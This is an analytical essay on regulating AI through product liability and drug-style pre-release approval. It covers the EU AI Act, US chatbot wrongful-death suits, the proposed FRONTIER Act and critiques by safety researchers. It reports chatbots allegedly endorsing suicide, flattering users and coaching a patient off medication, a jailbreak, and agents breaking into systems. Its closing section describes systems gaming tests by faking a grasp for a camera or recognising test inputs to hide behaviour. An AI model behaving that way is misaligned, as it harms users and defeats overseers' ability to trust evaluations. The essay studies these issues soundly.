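The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI as a product. It uses a method the EU developed in the 1980s and applies to toys, lifts and machinery. The law sets out in general terms what a safe product must achieve, and European standards bodies work out the technical details. Once a product has been assessed, its maker attaches the CE mark found on most toys and phone chargers in Europe. For many products the maker does the assessment itself, much as an American carmaker does.

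The act sorts AI systems into risk classes by use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. High-risk uses include hiring, lending, marking exams, policing and serving as a safety component in a product such as a lift. Chatbot providers have to make clear that users are talking to a machine, and people who publish deepfakes generally have to label them. The act adds almost no duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

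Suppose a company wants to sell a program that ranks job applicants. Under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, it has to identify how the program could harm applicants, check its training data for bias, keep technical records, and make sure that a recruiter can understand and overrule the rankings. The company then carries out a conformity assessment to check that it has met these duties. It can do this itself for recruitment software, but some products, including many medical devices, need an assessment by an outside body. The company then signs a declaration that the program meets the rules, attaches the CE mark and enters the program in an EU database. After the sale it must watch for problems and report serious incidents, and the authorities can make it withdraw the program.

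The company does not have to do any of this yet because of the postponement in July 2026. The duties will start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The delay happened partly because the standards bodies had not finished their work, so companies did not know exactly how to comply.

A model like those behind ChatGPT does not fit into a risk class, because its developer does not sell it for one use. The act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Every developer must document its model, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Developers of the most powerful models, which the act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The models do not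 need a CE mark. The EU's product law therefore includes rules on catastrophic risk, but the EU had to depart from the usual form of product law to write them.

### Is product law the right form?

Legal scholars have questioned the form of the EU's AI Act since the European Commission published a draft in 2021. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that year that the draft left too much to companies' own assessments and to private standards bodies. A committee of engineers is well placed to decide how hot a kettle's handle may get, but it has no special authority to decide how much worse a hiring program may treat one group of applicants than another. Trade unions and civil rights groups can seldom afford to take part in its meetings.

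Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, added two objections in a 2022 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Her first was that several companies may build, adapt and run an AI system, which can change at each stage, whereas a toy is finished when it leaves the factory. Her second was that the draft dealt with makers and business users and gave almost no rights to the people these systems are used to judge. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, who were both at the European University Institute in Florence, have argued that methods designed for physical dangers are a poor way to protect fundamental rights. An engineer can measure how often a brake fails, and society can agree on an acceptable failure rate, but it is much less clear what rate of unlawful discrimination would be acceptable.

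Lawmakers answered some of this criticism in the final act. People can now complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision that affects them. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess people for loans or life and health insurance, must consider the effects on people's rights before they use a high-risk system. Older laws still apply, so a rejected job applicant can sue the employer for discrimination even if the program had a CE mark.

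Supporters of regulating AI as a product also argue that this approach was practical, because the EU's clearest legal power is to set common rules for goods and services that cross borders. By using that power, the EU could pass the AI Act in about three years and rely on existing inspectors and standards bodies. A general law on fairness in automated decisions might have needed powers that member states never gave the EU.

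These replies are good on the rights of affected people but weaker on standards. The critics had warned that the act depended too much on a few private committees, and in 2026 the EU postponed the act's main duties partly because those committees were late.

### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act does not provide compensation for victims, so the EU covers this in a new Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. Under the new directive, software, including AI systems, is a product, except for free and open-source software shared outside a business. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A directive does not bind companies directly, so victims in a country that misses the deadline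 will mostly have to rely on that country's older law.

A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. This can be hard when the evidence is on the maker's servers, so a court can order the maker to disclose it, and will presume a defect if the maker refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can then try to prove otherwise. Makers are also liable for defects that they introduce through an update, or fail to repair with one, while the product is under their control.

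The directive covers only some kinds of damage, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It does not compensate job applicants whom a biased program rejects. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability law that might have helped them, but withdrew it in 2025.

Postponing the AI Act could also make the directive less useful. A court must presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, but victims can't rely on a breach of the high-risk duties until those duties begin.

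### Chatbots in American courts

The United States has no federal law of this kind, so victims mostly rely on state law. In a design-defect claim, a victim argues that a product's design makes it dangerous. Depending on the state, she may have to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or that the maker could have chosen a safer design. In a failure-to-warn claim, she argues that the maker knew or should have known about a danger and did not warn customers.

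Both claims usually require a product. Futurism's report on *Garcia v. Character Technologies* explains that technology companies prefer to describe what they sell as a service, like electricity, rather than a product, like a car. Megan Garcia brought that case after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a character on Character.AI, an app that offers chatbots with invented personalities. Garcia sued the app's developer and Google, which had close ties to the developer.

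The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with the companies. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and other judges do not have to follow Conway's ruling.

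*Raine v. OpenAI*, which is still open, concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, his parents claim both defective design and failure to warn. They bring each claim under strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, and under negligence, which does. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue under strict liability that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations.

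OpenAI denies that it is to blame and attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. It also says that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", ThePrint reports.

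The old case about car crashes makes it hard to accept OpenAI's argument that the use was unforeseeable. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in their chats with ChatGPT, so it can foresee that some of them will be teenagers. Even if the use was foreseeable, the Raines still have to show that a defect in ChatGPT helped cause Adam's death.

In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* reports that all the cases concern GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and that one San Francisco court will handle them before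 trial. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

Other cases test how far these claims reach. In April a federal judge allowed a suit against OpenAI to continue in a case about a man who killed his mother and himself, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). The judge reasoned that a similar case in a state court might not settle the matter, so the ruling is little evidence of whether ChatGPT is defective. In October OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product at all, according to Field's *OpenAI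 Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports on the case of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medicine, and that she died as a result. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, users cannot override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less protection. The parents' lawyers conclude that OpenAI knew how to design a limit that could have saved her.

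This is good evidence that a firm limit was technically possible, but weaker evidence that it would have made a better product, because a chatbot that refused every question about medicines could not tell someone whether two pills are safe to take together. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI could have blocked the dangerous plan without also blocking the useful answers.

On 14 October eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children at risk, and they rely on consumer protection law (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Such laws generally cover misleading claims about services as well as goods, so the states can avoid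 the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. The bill defines AI systems as products and would let people sue developers in federal court for designing a product defectively, failing to warn about it, breaking promises about it, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A company that uses someone else's system could be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused it. Developers could not escape liability through their terms of service. McCarty (2026) points out in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* that the bill would be a real change for companies that sell software as a service, because they have been less exposed to liability than companies that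 sell products.

The bill had not passed when Hawley announced another in September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he told a Senate hearing, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He would make companies liable for the actions of agents they recklessly designed, and users liable for the actions of agents they recklessly deployed. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

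Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence. He objected to executives who warn about the end of the world but do not accept responsibility for the damage their products cause. Liability appeals to people like him because they can support it without taking a side on catastrophic risk. But recklessness is much harder to prove than a defect. A developer that tested its agent with ordinary care and still missed a serious flaw might owe nothing under Hawley's new proposal, although it could be liable under the strict liability the Raines seek.

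### What the car model does well

The car model suits cases like Raine's and Wan's because they have an identifiable victim, a company that designed the product, and a written record of what the product did. In one respect these cases are easier to investigate than car crashes, because a chat log preserves every word, while a crash has to be reconstructed from physical evidence. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents that no regulator has seen.

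Liability also gives developers a reason to be careful before anyone writes a detailed rule. After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a child may be in distress. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. We cannot be sure that the lawsuits caused these changes, since politicians and journalists were also criticising the companies, but liability is supposed to encourage changes like these.

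### Where it strains

A regulator can set a stopping distance for a brake because a brake serves a single purpose. There is no equivalent figure for a general-purpose AI model, which one person uses to write a poem and another to plan a course of medicine. Writing a standard for each use would take years, and the standards would not cover new uses that customers found later.

This also makes it hard to say who the maker is. Suppose a bakery with five employees uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, although the chatbot's developer never offered it for that. Under the EU AI Act, someone who uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of a provider, so the bakery could have to answer for training data it has never seen.

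AI systems can also change after sale. This can make recalls much easier than for cars, because a developer can replace a faulty model for every customer in a day unless the model is open-weight, while some owners never bring in a recalled car. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and it began to withdraw the update within days. As that case shows, an update can also make an acceptable product defective without the customer doing anything, and a certificate based on tests of the earlier version would then be out of date.

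Causation is often the hardest part to prove. To test whether a seat belt would have saved someone, experts can crash two similar cars, one with a belted dummy and one with an unbelted dummy. When a teenager has died by suicide after using a chatbot, experts can give the same messages to a different model and see whether it responds more safely, which helps to show that a better design was feasible. But they can't find out what the teenager would have done after reading the safer response. Many people who discuss suicide with a chatbot were already in danger before they opened it, and a few may be alive because of what it told them.

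Kahane could estimate the effect of seat belts because the United States has kept a national record of fatal crashes since 1975, including details of the car and whether the victim wore a belt. No public body keeps a similar record of deaths and injuries involving chatbots, so courts have to judge each case largely on its own, and regulators cannot reliably tell whether a new safeguard is saving lives.

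## The drug model: approval before sale

In the United States, a drug company must test a new medicine on people and send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, and the FDA can refuse to let it go on sale. Chatbot makers do not have to find out how often their products hurt people. Since 2023 a mixed group of people have asked for an "FDA for AI", and in May 2026 a White House official seemed to promise one.

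### The disasters behind American drug law

In 1900 almost anyone in the United States could sell almost anything as a medicine. A 1906 law required honest labels, but it didn't require sellers to test their medicines or get permission to sell them. Ten years later government chemists found that a popular snake oil was mostly mineral oil. The seller, Clark Stanley, was fined $20, according to Emilia Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*.

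In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an early antibacterial drug in a sweet-tasting liquid so that children could swallow it easily. The liquid was a poison related to antifreeze, and nobody at the company had checked whether it was safe. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law prohibited selling untested medicines, so inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the alcohol-free product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines that contain alcohol.

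In 1938, Congress passed a law requiring companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA didn't object within the time limit, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

Frances Kelsey received an application to sell thalidomide in 1960, during her first month as an FDA reviewer. The sedative was already popular in Europe, where pregnant women also took it for morning sickness. Kelsey thought the evidence for its safety was poor, and she knew of reports of nerve damage in long-term users. She kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the 60-day review period. The company's representatives visited her dozens of times to press for approval. In 1961, reports came from Europe of babies born without arms or legs. Thalidomide caused severe defects in at least 10,000 children. Very few were American, and some of those were born to women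 who had taken samples the company gave doctors for testing.

In 1962, Congress reversed the default so that a company could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. The company had to show in well-controlled studies that the drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe. It also had to get patients' informed consent before testing a drug on them.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

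In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether this system would suit AI. They use the term "approval regulation" only for systems that combine compulsory tests with a veto based on the results. A rule that requires only tests, or only a licence, does not count.

A company with a new pill for high blood pressure first tests it on animals. If the results look good, the company asks the FDA for permission to try the pill on people. In Phase I, usually a few dozen healthy volunteers take it so researchers can learn which doses are toxic. In Phase II, perhaps a few hundred patients take it, and researchers see whether their blood pressure falls and what side effects they have. Phase III can involve thousands of patients. Researchers randomly assign them to the new pill or to a placebo or existing treatment,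 so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the pill.

The company then sends the FDA an enormous file with the trial results, details of how it makes the pill, and its proposed label. FDA scientists analyse the data themselves and sometimes reach a different conclusion from the company's. The agency can approve the pill for particular uses, refuse it, or ask for more evidence.

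After approval, the company has to report side effects, and the FDA can inspect its factories, change the label, require further trials or take the drug off the market. Oversight after approval is the weakest part of the system. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. A company has much less reason to finish these studies quickly once its drug is earning money.

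Before approval, a company has strong reasons to cooperate with the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell point out that firms test more than they otherwise would because the FDA requires stronger evidence than they would gather on their own. A firm with other drugs in development also wants the FDA to trust it next time. The AI Now Institute, which has studied the FDA as a model for AI, argues that doctors and scientists know far more about medicines because regulators made drug companies investigate them. Before that, it says, those companies were about as secretive as AI developers are now.

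### Harmful approvals and deadly delays

A regulator with a veto can err by approving a harmful drug or by blocking a beneficial one. The FDA made the first mistake when it approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The maker withdrew it five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

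A regulator can also delay a good drug. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure. The FDA first approved one in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. By some estimates, delays to these drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. In 1988 more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA because AIDS patients could not get experimental treatments.

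Officials have a stronger incentive to avoid approving a bad drug than to avoid delaying a good one. Everyone can see the victims of a bad drug and knows who approved it, but when a man dies of a heart attack while a drug that might have saved him awaits approval, his death looks like any other heart attack death.

How long to test a drug depends on the risks of delay and of early release. Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives in its first year, and a 10% chance of killing 5,000 people before anyone notices and withdraws it. A one-year trial would show which it is. Immediate release would save 900 lives and kill 500 people on average, so waiting for the trial would lead to 400 more deaths. If the bad version would kill 20,000 people, immediate release would kill 2,000 on average, and waiting would lead to 1,100 fewer deaths.

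The same reasoning applies to AI, but nobody knows the numbers for, say, a model that helps both hospitals and criminals find software flaws. The drug example also assumes that someone can withdraw a bad product, which is impossible once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

### Who wants an FDA for AI?

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" several years before ChatGPT. The idea became famous in May 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, told a Senate hearing that AI needed an FDA-like system to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale releases. Marcus has long argued that language models are less capable than their makers claim. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified at the same hearing and asked for an agency that would license the most capable models.

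In December 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had criticised the form of the EU's AI Act, worked out the idea in detail in *Safe before sale*. The report draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares foundation models, the general models on which companies build other products, with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. It concludes that the models are at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and potentially just as dangerous.

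Under the institute's plan, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run and document the training data. Outside auditors would test the model, and the developer would have to convince the regulator that the model was safe before releasing it. High-risk uses could need a second approval. For example, if a bank wanted to use an approved model to decide on loans, the financial regulator might have to approve that use. After release, developers would report accidents and near misses, and the regulator could make them restrict or retire a model.

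The AI Now Institute gathered experts on drugs and AI at about the same time and was more doubtful about approving the underlying models. It suggested in a memo that the FDA's methods suit applications best, because a regulator can ask whether a product with a definite purpose is safe and works. A trial in ordinary hospitals would probably have revealed that the sepsis tool missed two-thirds of cases. It is much harder to list everything that could go wrong with a model that people might use for anything.

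The AI Now Institute also wants governments to ask whether AI products work, whereas AI policy has mostly been about harm. Oncologists accept drugs that make patients very ill because those drugs shrink tumours, and a drug with the same side effects and no benefit would not be approved. Similarly, if the maker of a hiring program cannot show that it picks better employees than a quick look at applicants' CVs would, even a small risk of discrimination may be too much.

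Whether approval should apply to the model or the application depends partly on the harm. Discrimination in hiring usually depends on how an employer uses a program, so it makes sense to test the finished product. If a model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the danger exists in every product that gives access to the model without effective safeguards, so it makes more sense to test the model itself than to check each product separately.

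Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped organise the 2023 letter that asked AI developers to pause, and he fears that superintelligent machines could displace humanity. He nevertheless asked a Canadian parliamentary committee to treat AI "like any other industry", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Companies would have to convince independent, government-appointed experts that their products do more good than harm. He would start with child safety because, by his account, about 95% of Americans in both parties support it. Once companies have to show that their chatbots do not greatly increase the risk of suicide among children, lawmakers could add requirements that the systems not teach terrorists to make bioweapons and not be able to overthrow the government.

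The drug comparison appeals to people who disagree about almost everything else, including critics of the focus on extinction, people who fear extinction, and the head of a leading developer. Tegmark's plan could lead all of them to support the same first law, but its later steps are harder than he suggests. Testers can write to a chatbot as a depressed 14-year-old and have psychologists judge its answers, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model could overthrow a government.

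### Which of the conditions does frontier AI meet?

In a 2024 paper, Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that make approval regulation work for drugs. They consider frontier AI a poor fit in important respects, though not a hopeless one.

To approve a product before sale, a regulator needs to know what the product is. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients. Frontier AI does not stay the same in this way, because developers update their models and customers can retrain them or connect them to new tools, which may make them more dangerous. A regulator could reduce the problem by approving certain changes in advance, as the FDA already does for some medical devices that contain AI, but the maker has to describe those changes first.

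Approval before sale also requires regulators to know which firms to regulate. For now they largely do in frontier AI, because training a leading model is so expensive that only a few well-known companies can do it. That could change if training becomes cheaper. The condition already fails for the many firms that adapt other companies' models, since these firms often lack the staff and information to test them properly.

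The most serious problem is measuring the risk. Drug testers know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so researchers have standard blood tests for liver damage and decades of data on how often it leads to a transplant or death. The possible harms from a frontier model are hard to list, and their probabilities are even harder to estimate. Developers use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but they can look only for dangers they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than in use. Hacking is a partial exception, because testers can see whether a model breaks into a practice network.

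The regulator must also be able to see that the tests took place. Drug trials involve hospitals, doctors and patients, and the company has to register them with the FDA before they start. Frontier AI does not meet this condition, because a company can test a model on its own computers and never tell anyone about a bad result. A law could change that fairly quickly by giving inspectors access. Banks would also prefer privacy, but American agencies employ more than 60,000 people to examine them.

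Frontier AI only partly meets the separate condition that regulators can tell whether a company is developing a product at all. The largest training runs need huge data centres, whose owners could report the runs. It is harder to detect someone who modifies an existing model or steals a copy. A thief can use an unreleased model immediately, whereas a failed drug on a laboratory shelf seldom hurts anyone.

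Finally, enforcement has to be practical, which depends on the industry and the institutions around it. Having only a few frontier developers helps. But the FDA also relies on doctors who prescribe drugs and insurers who decide whether to pay for them. The AI Now Institute calls them a second line of defence when the FDA gets something wrong. Chatbots lack a similar check, because no independent professional decides whether a user, such as a teenager, needs one.

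Another difficulty is that dangerous software can spread from a country with no rules. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement would matter more for AI than for drugs. The history of drug regulation offers some hope. Europe used to have weaker rules than the United States, but its regulators moved towards the stricter American approach. Many economists would have expected companies to push American standards down.

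Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could start with registration, reporting and better tests, and learn from these whether a veto would work. The FDA developed this way. It had no veto over most drugs in 1906, and scientists were still improving the clinical trial when it gained one. They warn, however, that with this gradual approach the worst AI risks might arrive before the regulator is ready. That is a reason to start building tests and inspection powers now, since a government could not create them quickly in an emergency.

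### Delay, cost and free speech

*Out of Control*, which opposes an FDA for AI, observes that a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, while an AI model may be released and superseded in 10 to 15 months. A slow review could therefore last longer than the model's useful life. Because people use general-purpose models in medicine, science and business, a delay could also hold back work in all three fields.

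But much of a drug's development time has nothing to do with government paperwork. Carpenter and Ezell note that the experiments cost far more than the FDA's decision, and many of them are slow because human bodies take time to respond. Testers can put thousands of questions to an AI model in an hour. During testing, the public can keep using the previous model and misses only the new one's improvements, whereas a patient with an untreatable cancer has no previous drug to fall back on.

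But a fast review would miss harms that develop slowly, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a companion chatbot. A new model can also differ greatly from the old one, for example by finding security flaws that the old one missed. Regulators could let hospitals and software makers use new models before approval, much as the FDA lets some seriously ill patients take unapproved drugs.

Critics object that large companies can pay for the lawyers and long trials that approval requires, while start-ups and universities cannot. Supporters of approval accept much of this. Javorsky, who works at the Future of Life Institute and wants an FDA for AI, writes that the cost of drug regulation prices out many smaller companies, which often have the most original ideas. She also notes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about 80-fold between 1950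 and 2010, and thinks regulators' growing caution is partly to blame.

One answer is to regulate only the largest developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter rules for small companies with few users. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford a test. This approach works less well when a small company adapts a powerful open-weight model, because the resulting model could be dangerous even though the company has little money.

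The regulator would also need funding, and the Ada Lovelace Institute favours compulsory fees from industry. The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and the AI Now Institute warns that these fees give the companies influence over the agency. Funding the regulator through taxes would avoid this, but its budget would then depend on politicians, whom the companies also lobby.

The free speech objection is mainly American, and perhaps the hardest to answer in advance. Out of Control argues that a model produces information, so requiring permission to release one looks like prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before it happens. American courts almost never allow this.

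The AI Now Institute suggests that Congress could require approval to sell a model rather than to market it, since advertising is a form of speech. A law would also be easier to defend if it covered an agent's ability to break into a bank but not the opinions a chatbot expresses. Judge Conway made a similar distinction in the Character.AI case when she separated the app's design from its characters' ideas. But these distinctions would not help much with a researcher who publishes a model's weights for free, because he sells nothing and can argue that he is publishing his research. It is unclear whether a licensing law could cover him.

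### "Just like an FDA drug"

American officials started to take approval seriously after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skills. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release such models after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon backed away from the idea and said Trump would support innovators, not bureaucracy.

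Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the signing a few hours before. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reported that Trump said he was worried about America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had also objected.

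The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is very different from drug regulation. It directs officials to develop a secret test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom they and the government choose together. The order creates no such test for biological weapons or for harm to children.

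The NSA can therefore test a model but cannot block its release. Sacks and another official pressed for a clause that rules out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the shorter review was only a minor win for the industry, which still feared that the voluntary system would become compulsory.

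Ten days later the government used export controls to force two models off the market. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and a more powerful version, Mythos 5, to selected customers. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) cites reports that Amazon had told officials about a Mythos 5 jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that threatened national security.

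The department eased some of the limits on 26 June and removed the rest four days later. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had promised to address the security risks and work with the government on standards for later models (Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). He also wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request, to partners the administration had approved.

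For a few weeks, the United States had something close to approval regulation for at least two companies. The episode showed that the government could act quickly and that a developer would comply. But drug companies tolerate the FDA's veto because they know in advance what evidence they need and can challenge a refusal, and the AI developers had neither assurance. The Commerce Department acted through a private letter, and lawyers doubted whether export controls apply to people who only use a model. A future administration could use the same power against a company it disliked for other reasons, and Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute.

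### Bills that would let the government block a model

Two days before its models went offline, Anthropic had asked Congress to give the government the power to block dangerous models. Its proposal is a policy framework, not a draft bill. Quartz (2026) reported that it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the same figure the EU uses. According to Anthropic (2026), revenue and spending thresholds would limit the duties to very large developers. These companies would have to test for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, publish the findings and answer to an agency that could act on those findings.

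Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) lists the risks as biological weapons, major cyber-attacks, AI that escapes control, and dangerous automated research. The proposal would not cover a biased hiring program or a chatbot that encourages suicide, so it is much narrower than Tegmark's or the Ada Lovelace Institute's. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to protect its own position. Anthropic can afford tests more easily than a new rival, but thresholds that exempt small companies weaken this objection.

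On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the introduction of the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives, joined by two more members from each party. The bill would give developers duties that grow with their size, such as publishing information about their models and managing risks, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would also need independent audits. Licensed private verifiers would do much of the checking, and Congress's audit office would report each year on whether they were independent of the industry.

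The bill's strongest power is for emergencies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, a standard the poisonous medicine of 1937 would have met.

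Unlike a drug company, a developer would not need the government's permission to release its product. Officials would have to find the danger and show that it was imminent, whereas the 1962 drug law requires a company to show that its drug is safe. Unclear evidence is enough to keep a drug off the market, but it would not be enough to remove a model. That is probably right while nobody can say what would prove a frontier model safe. It also means that the emergency power's effectiveness will depend on the quality of the tests and audits the secretary uses to decide when to act.

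In late July, Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl News report that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing their own bill, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the House bill still in committee in September. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

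## Why safety researchers say product safety is not enough

Approval rules let a regulator stop a product just before its public release. Many safety researchers think this is too late for the most capable AI systems, because by then the company has built and run the system and may have used it internally. Rick Korzekwa gave an early, clear statement of this view in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading.

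### Trouble before the factory gate

Korzekwa uses "product safety model" for any policy under which a company develops a system, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. One of his examples is a diagram in a 2022 US Department of Defense report, in which formal evaluation starts only after the department has developed or bought the system. This order makes sense for cars because a faulty brake line doesn't endanger the public until someone drives the car on a public road. Inspecting the car before it leaves the factory is therefore early enough to prevent a crash.

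Korzekwa argues that an inspector might not be able to tell whether a finished advanced AI system is safe, and that the system might have done damage before she saw it.

He doubts the inspection because a system can learn to pass a test without learning what the test is supposed to measure. In one experiment, people watched a simulated robot through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping. In another, a program designed an electronic circuit that worked, but the researchers couldn't explain how. When they swapped its transistors for supposedly identical ones, the circuit's output frequency changed by as much as 30%.

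The most worrying of his examples comes from Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop the digital creatures in his evolution simulation from reproducing faster. Whenever a creature mutated, he measured its reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if the rate had gone up. This worked at first, but the rates in the main simulation began to rise again. Ofria discovered that he was using the same inputs in every test, and that the creatures had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop reproducing.

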